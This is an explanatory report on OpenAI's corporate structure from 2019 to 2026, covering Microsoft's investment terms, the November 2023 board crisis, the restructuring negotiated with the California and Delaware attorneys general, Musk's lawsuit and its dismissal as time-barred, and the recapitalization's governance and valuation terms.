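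Microsoft also had more say than the phrase "no voting rights" suggests. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, the company needed its limited partners' approval to merge, dissolve, restructure itself or pay money out to partners, among other things. Approval required the consent of partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. If that figure includes the full $1 billion, the other limited partners had contributed about $176 million in total. Microsoft could not choose directors or give the board orders, but it could block a change in the structure. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft was also entitled to a seat on the charity's board but had not taken it up. It still had no seat in November 2023.

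Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023, which brought the total to about $13 billion. OpenAI's priorities moved toward products over the same period. In 2019 it had written that it could create the most value by focusing exclusively on new technology, "not commercial products". In February 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". By 2022, the goal people at OpenAI cited most often was $100 million in revenue, according to notes kept by Mira Murati, then a vice president there. Murati testified that Altman had called this important for keeping Microsoft's investment coming.

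None of this broke the 2019 rules, which let the company pursue profit as long as the mission came first. But it meant the directors were supervising a business whose next funding round depended on sales, and they were not always well informed about it. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and found out from social media. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but accepted that he had probably not emailed it about this release.

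### Lower caps that could rise

OpenAI gave later investors lower multiples, as it had said it would. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is an average of about seven times its $13 billion investment. A seven-times cap is much more likely to limit returns than a 100-times cap.

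David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side called as an expert, testified that under the 2023 terms OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay every holder its target (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Of that, $92 billion would go to Microsoft and $6.08 billion to the charity, which had contributed intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. Roughly $177 billion was left for employees and other investors. The charity's target was 100 times its contribution, the same multiple as the first investors received, but only 2.2% of the total.

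Schizer's comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2019 design, because the charity was always meant to benefit mainly from what was left after everyone else reached their limit. It would have received very little at $275 billion but most of the money at $1 trillion. The charity's share therefore depended heavily on the threshold, which was set to rise under the new terms. Microsoft's target would increase by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it, on top of adjustments for inflation. If OpenAI paid nothing, the $92 billion target would grow to about $110 billion after one increase and $191 billion after four. The Economist's *Non-profit motives* described the 20% increase as a change to the cap on investors in general. If it applied to the first round, the $10 million investor's limit of $1 billion would pass $6 billion after ten increases.

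A cap that rises by 20% a year is a weak limit, because an investor reaches it only if the investment grows faster than that, and few companies manage this for long. If OpenAI's value grew more slowly, the charity would get further each year from receiving its share above the caps, even while the business was doing well. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended the terms at trial by saying that the return could just as easily have been zero or negative. That is a fair argument for giving Microsoft a high return, but it does not explain why the cap had to keep rising. Investors do, however, often ask for compensation when they have to wait.

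The terms also made it harder for OpenAI to raise money from anyone else. *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI's Future Profits* (Holmes, Drew and Koehn) reported that some investors hoped Microsoft would give up part of its claim, because that claim reduced the value of their own shares. Microsoft could veto any change to its profit rights, and its executives did not want one. The caps lasted until the 2025 recapitalization, when investors exchanged their profit shares for ordinary stock, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains.

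### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the charity's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Any four of them could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive without asking investors or employees. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman.

The night before, the board had told Murati, by then chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. Murati warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon that he was being removed. The board said in a short public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It also removed Brockman as a director, and he quit his job as president that night. The head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and several other researchers resigned too. Scott wrote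 that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would follow.

On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could take in Altman and anyone who left with him. Microsoft put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and that night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave.

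The directors began negotiating their own replacements. On Tuesday Altman discussed candidates by text message with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Nadella replied "No" to one person, and Scott replied "strong strong no" to another. Altman proposed a board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director who would stay. OpenAI announced that night that Altman would return as chief executive under these three directors.

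Nobody had outvoted the old board, and no court had overruled it. Employees had no votes, but they could resign, and most of OpenAI's value depended on their staying. Resigning would normally have meant giving up a great deal of unvested equity, but Microsoft's offer to match it removed much of that loss. Toner testified that the offer made the threats to leave more credible and "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the mission. Microsoft already ran the computers OpenAI relied on and had a license to OpenAI's technology, though some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft could have continued much of the work with the same people.

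The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. At the 2026 trial, former directors cited a "consistent pattern of lying" and concerns about safety protocols.

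### Whether the form failed

Critics of the structure can argue that the charity's control meant little once the business had grown. The board could replace the chief executive only if employees agreed to work for the new one, and employees held equity whose value depended on commercial success. The board also needed Microsoft to keep supplying computing, and Microsoft too had a financial stake in that success. Even a board with good reasons that had acted well would have faced the risk that both would leave. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, went further and said that a for-profit corporation had in effect chosen the directors of a charity. Taylor replied at trial that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one. Both descriptions are accurate, but Toberoff's better reflects who held the bargaining power.

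The other reading is that the board had real power but used it badly. It dismissed a popular chief executive with almost no preparation, and the interim leader it chose lasted two days. Its public explanation was too vague to persuade Altman's supporters. Nadella testified that he could not get a straight answer about why Altman was fired, called the episode "amateur city", and suspected jealousy or miscommunication. He had an obvious interest in Altman's return, but WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted in haste, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. If they had documented specific failures, presented them to senior staff beforehand and had a successor ready, fewer employees might have threatened to leave and Microsoft might have waited.

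The second reading explains why the board lost so quickly, and the first explains why it had so little room for error. The board's bad handling led nearly all the employees to threaten to leave. A charity that owned a chain of shops could have survived equally bad handling because it would have kept most of its assets, but the directors of OpenAI, Inc. controlled companies whose main assets were skilled people and rented computers. OpenAI's *Our structure* maintains that the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the for-profit, which was legally true throughout the five days.

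The episode is weaker evidence of how the partnership would work in the situation OpenAI designed it for, in which the board gives up profit for safety. The directors did not publicly cite safety as a reason for dismissing Altman, so employees never had to choose openly between the mission and their equity. Some might have backed the board if it had asked them to delay a dangerous model. But their financial interests, and Microsoft's, would still have favored releasing it.

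## How OpenAI's attempt to end nonprofit control was contested, 2024–2026

Less than a year after Altman's dismissal and return, OpenAI began raising money on terms based on the expectation that it would change its structure. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital put in $6.6 billion in October 2024. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a round of about $40 billion.

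| Term | October 2024 round | SoftBank round, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $6.6 billion | Up to $40 billion |
| Valuation, including the new money | $157 billion | $300 billion |
| Deadline for restructuring | Two years | December 31, 2025 |
| Penalty for missing it | Investors could ask for their money back | SoftBank could cut the round to $20 billion |

Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round bought notes that would convert to shares only after OpenAI had restructured and lifted the caps on returns. SoftBank and its partners owed a first $10 billion in April 2025 whether or not OpenAI restructured, but $20 billion of the remaining $30 billion depended on the restructuring. OpenAI had published a plan by then, but no regulator had agreed to it.

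### The December 2024 plan

OpenAI announced the plan on December 27, 2024. The capped-profit company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), which would run and control the whole business. The charity would exchange its claim on profits for shares in the PBC, and independent financial advisers would set their value. It would also hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The shares would have made it one of the richest charities in the world, but its directors would no longer have chosen the people who ran OpenAI.

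The main reason OpenAI gave was that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It added that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, or let the charity easily do more than control the business.

These are good reasons for removing the caps, but weaker ones for removing the charity's control. Investors often buy ordinary shares in companies where someone else elects the board, as they do in founder-controlled technology companies. OpenAI did not mention the events of November 2023 among its reasons, but anyone about to invest billions of dollars had recently seen four directors of the charity come close to losing the entire staff. Such an investor would have had an obvious motive to want the charity's control removed.

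### Who could stop it

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could both investigate the plan and sue to block it. Kathleen Jennings of Delaware had authority over the charity because OpenAI had incorporated it there, and Rob Bonta of California had authority because OpenAI had its headquarters and much of its property in the state. On December 30, three days after the announcement, Jennings told the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit that she was reviewing whether the transaction was consistent with the charity's purpose and its directors' duties.

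Even a weak case would have given the attorneys general a great deal of leverage. A suit by either state could easily have lasted beyond the end of 2025, and SoftBank could then have withheld $20 billion even if OpenAI eventually won. OpenAI therefore needed both officials to promise before then that they would not sue.

Microsoft could also block the plan because its contracts gave it a veto over changes to its profit rights. But it was bargaining over its own share and its access to OpenAI's technology, and had no particular reason to defend the charity's control of the company.

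Most other opponents could only try to persuade people with legal power. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits and labor groups that included the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned Bonta in April 2025. The coalition was mainly concerned about the charity's assets, which it argued belonged to the public and which OpenAI had failed to protect. It wanted the state to secure the full value of those assets for charitable use.

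The same month, Not For Private Gain, whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, AI researchers, law professors and Nobel laureates, made a different argument to both attorneys general. It argued that control over the development of AGI was the charity's most important asset and that no sum of money could replace it, because a charity meant to ensure that AGI benefited humanity could do more by governing a leading developer than by giving grants to hospitals. It also objected that OpenAI had justified the plan by its need to compete, although helping OpenAI win was not part of the charity's legal purpose.

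The two campaigns asked for somewhat different things. By the coalition's reasoning, a high enough price could have made the December plan acceptable, whereas Not For Private Gain considered it unacceptable at any price.

Twelve former employees took a similar position in April 2025, when they asked through Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig to file a brief in Musk's case. They argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. Such a brief can inform a judge, but it does not make them parties to the case or entitle them to any remedy.

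Musk was the only opponent outside government with a live lawsuit over the charity's assets. He asked the court to stop the conversion until trial. On March 4, 2025, US District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused because he had "not demonstrated likelihood of success on the merits", but she offered to hold an early trial, Fortune (2025) reported. Musk's side also asked California to join the suit. Bonta's office declined in April, saying it did not see how the case served the public interest.

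### A price for the charity

Musk, who was suing to protect the charity's assets, had meanwhile tried to buy them. In January 2025 his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, asked both attorneys general to make OpenAI open the assets to bidders. On February 10 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for all of them, which would have included control of the business. Altman turned the offer down the same day. The board rejected it unanimously on February 14, and Bret Taylor, its chair, said OpenAI was not for sale.

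Musk's bid made the December plan harder to defend. A charity that gives up assets should receive fair value for them, and until February the only planned measure of that value was the opinion of advisers whom OpenAI would choose. The bid added a measure from outside the company. Early press reports had suggested that the charity might receive about a quarter of the new company, or roughly $39 billion at the October 2024 valuation, and Musk had offered two and a half times as much.

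The share of OpenAI that would match his offer depends on what the whole company was worth:

| Valuation of OpenAI | Share worth $97.4 billion |
|---|---|
| $157 billion, in October 2024 | 62% |
| $260 billion, SoftBank's price before its own money | 37% |
| $500 billion, in October 2025 | 19% |

At OpenAI's valuation when Musk bid, a quarter of the company looked like far too little for the charity. By the time OpenAI completed its restructuring, the charity's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, well above the bid. Most of this change came from the rise in OpenAI's value, since the charity's share of the company was about what early reports had predicted.

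Musk's $97.4 billion offer was a poor measure of fair value because he owned a competitor, xAI, which would have gained from taking over OpenAI or delaying it. He said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI kept its charitable mission and stopped trying to sell its assets. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that he was offering to buy these assets while arguing in court that they could not go to private owners. OpenAI called the offer a sham in the countersuit it filed that April.

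But the bid helped the critics because it was an offer for control, and buyers generally pay more for shares that carry it. The charity would also have lost control under the December plan, so it should have been paid extra for that. Its right to all profits above the caps on investors' returns was even harder to price, since the value depended mostly on whether OpenAI built AGI. Honest advisers who disagreed about how likely that was could have reached very different figures.

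### The May 2025 reversal

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all. The business would still become a PBC and drop its caps on returns, and the nonprofit would be a large shareholder in it.

Taylor said that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of the two attorneys general. Altman gave employees the same account. He still wanted to remove the caps, which he said had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AGI but not in a world with many. He wrote that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" and that this was "not a sale".

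If the charity kept control, nobody had to put a value on that control, and Musk's bid became much less useful as a comparison in the dispute over price. But the charity was still giving up its claim to profits above the caps, so the attorneys general still had to consider whether its new shares were worth as much as that claim.

The reversal also came four days after Gonzalez Rogers allowed Musk's claims of fraud and unjust enrichment to proceed, but that ruling is unlikely to have been the main cause. She had already declined to stop the conversion, a trial was many months away, and keeping nonprofit control did not end the lawsuit. Toberoff said on the day of the reversal that Musk would continue the suit.

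SoftBank went ahead despite the change and completed its full commitment by the end of December 2025. It wanted ordinary shares without a cap but could accept a nonprofit choosing the directors, so the December 2024 plan had gone further than OpenAI's largest new investor required. OpenAI's argument that it needed to end nonprofit control to raise capital looks weak in hindsight, although the directors could not have been sure of this at the time.

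### Six more months of review

The attorneys general kept reviewing the new plan until October, and their questions went beyond the value of the shares. In September 2025, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI about deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots, including the suicide of a young Californian who had used ChatGPT. They told the company that their review included safety because it was part of OpenAI's charitable mission.

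That fall, OpenAI's lawyers also used the Musk case to subpoena several nonprofits that had opposed the restructuring, asking about their funding and communications. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind the groups. Several of them said he was not and described the subpoenas as intimidation.

OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California on October 27, and Jennings published a statement of non-objection the next day. Both states attached conditions on governance and safety. OpenAI completed its recapitalization on October 28, a little over two months before SoftBank's deadline. Murray and Andhov (2026) write in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the negotiations with the two states lasted nearly a year.

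Each attorney general agreed not to challenge the transaction on the negotiated terms, which is narrower than approving it. No judge examined whether the transaction was fair to the charity or consistent with the purpose for which donors had given. Because the talks were private, outsiders cannot tell which concessions the states sought but did not get.

### Musk's case narrows

Musk's case reached a jury six months after the recapitalization. He had first sued in a California state court in February 2024, but withdrew that case in June. He sued again on August 5, 2024, this time in federal court, with a complaint that eventually contained 26 claims.

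Gonzalez Rogers dismissed some of Musk's claims but kept the core ones. She let the unjust enrichment claim continue because Musk had adequately alleged that the defendants "unjustly retained the benefit" of money they had solicited, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*. In January 2026 she refused to dismiss the charitable trust claim before trial, although she found the evidence for it unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

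On April 24, days before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims to "streamline" the case. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported that this left two of his 26 claims. He still alleged that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and had unjustly enriched themselves, and he accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. Without the fraud claims, he no longer had to prove that Altman and Brockman had meant to deceive him when he gave the money.

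The two remaining claims belong to equity, a branch of law in which judges traditionally decide cases without a jury. Gonzalez Rogers used a jury anyway, but only to advise her. According to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*, she also split the trial into two phases, the first to determine whether the defendants were liable and the second, if necessary, to determine remedies.

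In his *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), filed on April 7, Musk said he had sued to stop private interests from taking over a public charity. According to the Grunin Center, he wanted the court to undo the conversion to a PBC, remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and remove both Altman and Brockman as officers of the business. He also wanted the two men to give their equity and other gains to the charity, and promised to take none of the money himself.

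With that promise, Musk answered the objection that he was suing to enrich himself. He still had a competitive interest in the outcome, because xAI would have benefited if a court had forced OpenAI to restructure again.

### Three weeks of testimony and one question

The trial began in Oakland on April 28, 2026. Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, argued that "you can't steal a charity". He acknowledged that the nonprofit owned about a quarter of the business, but compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. William Savitt, representing OpenAI, told the jury that Musk had demanded control, left when he could not get it, and sued only after founding a competitor.

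Much of this did not affect the verdict, because the defendants also argued that Musk had sued too late, and the verdict form put that question first. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that a plaintiff has three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust. Counted back from August 5, 2024, that period began on August 5, 2021, so the jury had to consider whether the claim had arisen before that date and whether Musk knew or should have known about it before then.

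OpenAI could point to several events before that date. Musk stopped his direct donations in 2017, his wealth manager read the draft terms of the capped-profit partnership in 2018, and OpenAI announced the partnership publicly in 2019. If creating a profit-making business under the charity was the breach, Musk had at least five years' notice of it before he sued in federal court.

Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. He said that deal had removed the caps on profit, which overstated the change. The 2023 terms let Microsoft's cap rise over time, but the caps remained until 2025. Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case over timing because the two sides disagreed about the facts, and she left that disagreement to the jury.

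On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that both claims, and the claim against Microsoft, had been filed too late. The judge had already begun hearing evidence on remedies, including an hour of testimony from Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan. Wazzan attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the $38 million Musk had donated.

Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected the jury's advice, but she accepted it at once and dismissed the claims because they were filed too late. She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the claims "on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

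### What the jury did not decide

To rule for Musk, the court would have had to find that his gifts and his exchanges with the founders had created a charitable trust with specific terms, and that the defendants broke those terms. The jury answered neither question. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published, shows answers only about timing.

Both sides claimed more than the verdict decided. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and wrote that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, but no court has found that they did. Savitt said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "not facts" and that the facts showed OpenAI to be a mission-driven nonprofit, but the jury made no finding on whether it was one. He had more support for calling the decision substantive, because the jurors had to reject Musk's account of when he learned what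 OpenAI was doing.

The time limit makes it especially hard to challenge a charity that changes gradually. A donor who sued over the partnership in 2019 would have met the deadline but had a weaker case, because the charity still ran the business and was due to receive everything above the caps. The evidence that private interests were taking over grew stronger with each later deal, but the time to challenge the original arrangement ran out. Murray and Andhov conclude more broadly from the verdict that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit governance rules.

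Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle to win, because the date his time to sue ran out was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by good evidence. Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to concern a narrow issue, such as when a reasonable person should have realized that OpenAI had changed. If Musk won on that issue, the likely result would be another trial, with the charitable trust question still open.

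Musk has also continued to pursue separate claims that OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft harms competition. Within days of the verdict, his lawyers were preparing for a possible second phase on these claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). In July he won an order that could lead the court to consider them, though *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) noted that the judge was skeptical. Because these claims concern competition, they would not settle whether anyone diverted charitable assets.

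The verdict binds Musk and the defendants. It did not settle what a state could prove about the same events, because neither attorney general was a party to the case. But both states had already agreed not to object to the recapitalization, so a new challenge from either seems unlikely unless OpenAI breaks the agreed conditions.

### How much the regulators decided

The Grunin Center describes the state attorneys general as the referees of OpenAI's restructuring, and the sequence of events mostly supports this. In March 2025, the federal court refused to stop the conversion. OpenAI later gave up its plan to end nonprofit control while it was negotiating with two attorneys general who could have delayed the restructuring past SoftBank's deadline. The only donor to sue lost in 2026, after OpenAI had finished restructuring.

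Taylor's statement in May 2025 is useful evidence but not conclusive. OpenAI still needed both attorneys general to allow the new plan, so it had a strong reason to credit them publicly. Taylor also credited civic leaders, and Not For Private Gain had asked for the nonprofit to keep control less than two weeks before OpenAI agreed to it. The campaigners may have helped the attorneys general decide what to ask for, or made it easier for them to insist. OpenAI seems unlikely to have changed course for an open letter alone, since it could have ignored one without legal consequences.

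Musk's contribution is harder to assess. His lawsuit and bid attracted attention to the charity's assets months before the attorneys general finished their reviews, and the suit prompted Jennings to announce hers in court. But his stake in a competitor also let OpenAI present opposition to the plan as an attack by a rival. Bonta's office avoided associating itself with him.

Regulators probably preserved the nonprofit's control over the board, but they had less effect on the economic terms, which investors largely determined. Investors got the uncapped shares they wanted, and the nonprofit lost its right to all returns above the caps. The attorneys general could have fought this, but they settled for the nonprofit receiving a large stake in the new company.

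Courts mattered even though no judge ordered OpenAI to change anything, because the attorneys general could bargain using their power to sue. OpenAI could not be sure how long a case would take or how it would end. In October 2025, it was seeking the California attorney general's agreement not to sue. In April 2026, shortly before the trial, it asked the same office to intervene against Musk.

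## What OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization changed

OpenAI completed its recapitalization on October 28, 2025. It replaced the capped-profit company with OpenAI Group PBC, a Delaware public benefit corporation that issues ordinary shares, and renamed the charity the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation kept the power to choose OpenAI Group's directors. It gave up its claim to all profit above the caps and received about a quarter of the shares instead.

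| | Before October 28, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose duty | The mission came before profit in every decision | On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission; on everything else, they balance it against stockholders' interests |
| Control right | The charity ran the business through a company it owned | The Foundation elects all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them; other stockholders can remove some |
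| Economic right | Investors' returns stopped at a cap, and the charity was due the rest | Everyone holds uncapped shares, of which the Foundation received about 26% |

OpenAI said the new structure would let it raise capital and attract and keep the staff it needed. Taylor (2025), the chair of its board, gave a further reason in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

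### Who owns OpenAI Group

When the deal closed, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of these shares rise and fall in value together. The Foundation would have to sell shares or borrow against them before it could spend the $130 billion.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to buy more shares later at a set price. The Foundation will get these shares only if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases the further the price is above that level. A tenfold rise would require average growth of about 16.6% a year and, if the company issued no new shares, would value it at about $5 trillion. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but has not disclosed the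 number of shares.

Besides receiving stock, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models that an independent panel verifies as AGI, according to Fortune. In return, it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft. Microsoft's earlier rights had excluded AGI, so the charity could have kept AGI off the market altogether. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls the end of that option a "poignant loss".

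### OpenAI's Class N stock

The Foundation's 26% stake is common stock, but its power over the board comes from a separate class, Class N, which only the Foundation holds. Donovan reports in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* that the company's charter authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock. The single share above 17.87 billion is presumably the Class N share.

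The Foundation holds the Class N shares, which let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace any of them at any time. It would keep this right even if it sold its entire 26% stake.

Class N stock also carries vetoes, listed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, to sell the company or its material assets, or to issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval to create most other kinds of stock that vote on directors, and to change its charter or bylaws in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm.

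Stockholders other than the Foundation cannot elect directors, but they can remove them by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain, which cites the charter. They may remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, which meant two people on the seven-member board of October 2025. The Foundation would then fill the empty seats.

The Foundation's common stock makes a two-thirds vote to remove directors hard to win. If each share carries one vote, two-thirds of the total is about 90% of the shares that everyone else held at closing, so employees and other investors could not reach it without Microsoft. If the Foundation sold its stock, the threshold would still be two-thirds, but the other holders would own all the shares and could reach it even if Microsoft voted against them. The Foundation can therefore sell its shares and still elect directors, but those directors would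 be easier to remove.

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board can also decide to give up the Class N stock, which would end the rights the memorandum describes. The Foundation must give the California attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's right to appoint directors. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but not the power to veto the decision.

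Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a vote of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive, according to an analysis by Schizer, Musk's expert witness, described in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The rule that the charity's board used in November 2023 required only a simple majority of that board. The number of votes needed was similar when the rule changed, at four of the company's six non-employee directors compared with five of the eight members of the charity's board, which included Altman. The bigger change was moving the decision from the charity's board to the company's, although the charity could still get the outcome it wanted by first replacing the company's directors.

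OpenAI may have given the charity special votes to prevent a hostile takeover as well as to protect the mission. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025, the month of Musk's bid, that OpenAI was considering such votes as a takeover defense. An investor cannot gain control of the company by buying shares if the charity appoints its board. If the charity's directors are mostly loyal to the business, the special stock mainly protects them from large investors such as Microsoft.

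### What California and Delaware required

The two attorneys general obtained nearly identical promises, about 20 in all. Under the most important one, OpenAI Group's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

This rule is much stricter than the usual balancing duty in a benefit corporation. A board deciding whether to delay a model for more safety tests could not count the lost revenue as a cost to stockholders. It could perhaps still decide against the delay by arguing that the revenue would pay for research that serves the mission, or that falling behind a less careful competitor would harm humanity.

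The rule's effect also depends heavily on which decisions count as safety and security issues. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase. The rule clearly covers testing a model for dangerous abilities, but *Not For Private Gain* criticizes it for not explicitly covering matters such as lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is responsible for enforcing this priority. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The details are in that contract and a September 2024 board resolution, neither of which OpenAI has published.

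The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and cannot sit on the company's. The chair can attend all of the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, has held the post since before the recapitalization.

Most of the other conditions let the Foundation and the states find out what the company is doing. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance that September.

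| Condition | What was public by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Group gives the Foundation staff, technology and other support without charge; if they disagree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides | The agreement was not public, and no staff were known to work on oversight |
| Most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent, as judged by its own board | Only Altman was an employee, but several others had business ties to OpenAI |
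| OpenAI Group reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | No report yet; the first was due around the end of October |
| Senior staff meet the California attorney general's office quarterly, and members of a Foundation committee do so twice a year | Nothing about the meetings |
| OpenAI Group publishes the 2018 Charter as the principles behind its mission | The Charter was still on OpenAI's website |

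The last condition brings back the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and help it instead. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the promise is not in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, and according to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

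California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure safety came first, charitable assets served their intended purpose and OpenAI stayed in California. The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can leave it without the other's consent. California may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the transactions that require notice. These terms give the state more regular information than it has about most charities, though it now supervises an owner of the business rather than its manager.

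### Cap against equity

The price the charity received is harder to judge because OpenAI never published its caps in full. A rough comparison is possible if we assume that OpenAI eventually pays out its entire value, and that under the old terms the charity would have received 2.2% of the money until all the other holders reached their caps, and everything after that.

The 2.2% comes from Schizer's figures for the 2023 terms, under which the limits totaled $275 billion. That total was due to grow, so the table also shows $1 trillion. If the total grew at the 20% annual rate set for Microsoft, it would pass $1 trillion after eight increases. The table leaves out the warrant, taxes and any dilution of the Foundation's shares.

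| What the charity receives | OpenAI pays out $500 billion | OpenAI pays out $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Old terms, limits total $275 billion | $231 billion | $4.73 trillion |
| Old terms, limits total $1 trillion | $11 billion | $4.02 trillion |
| 26% stake | $130 billion | $1.3 trillion |

The old terms were better for the charity once payouts exceeded the holders' combined cap by about a third. At $5 trillion, the charity does far worse with the stake than under the old terms, whichever cap applies, while at $500 billion the better arrangement depends on the cap.

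Because the outcome was uncertain in 2025, the attorneys general had to compare a stake that paid a share of every outcome with an old claim that paid very little unless OpenAI became enormous. Suppose the limits total $1 trillion, and OpenAI will pay out either $200 billion or $5 trillion. If the chance of the larger payout is 1%, the stake is worth about $64 billion on average and the old claim about $45 billion. If the chance is 10%, the stake is worth $177 billion and the old claim $406 billion. The two are worth the same when the chance is roughly 1.7%.

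An adviser who considered AGI a remote possibility could therefore honestly call the exchange generous, while one who shared OpenAI's own expectations would probably have called it a bad deal. Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of that year. AGI would not guarantee payouts of $5 trillion, since competitors might build it too and force prices down. But it is awkward for a company to predict AGI so soon and also treat the profits above its caps as worth little.

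### Whether the charity got a fair price

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the charity had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and had given up much of them. He considered this theft even though the charity kept part of its stake. His description of the old stake is plausible if the profit caps were low or an enormous payout was likely. If neither was true, the charity may have come out ahead.

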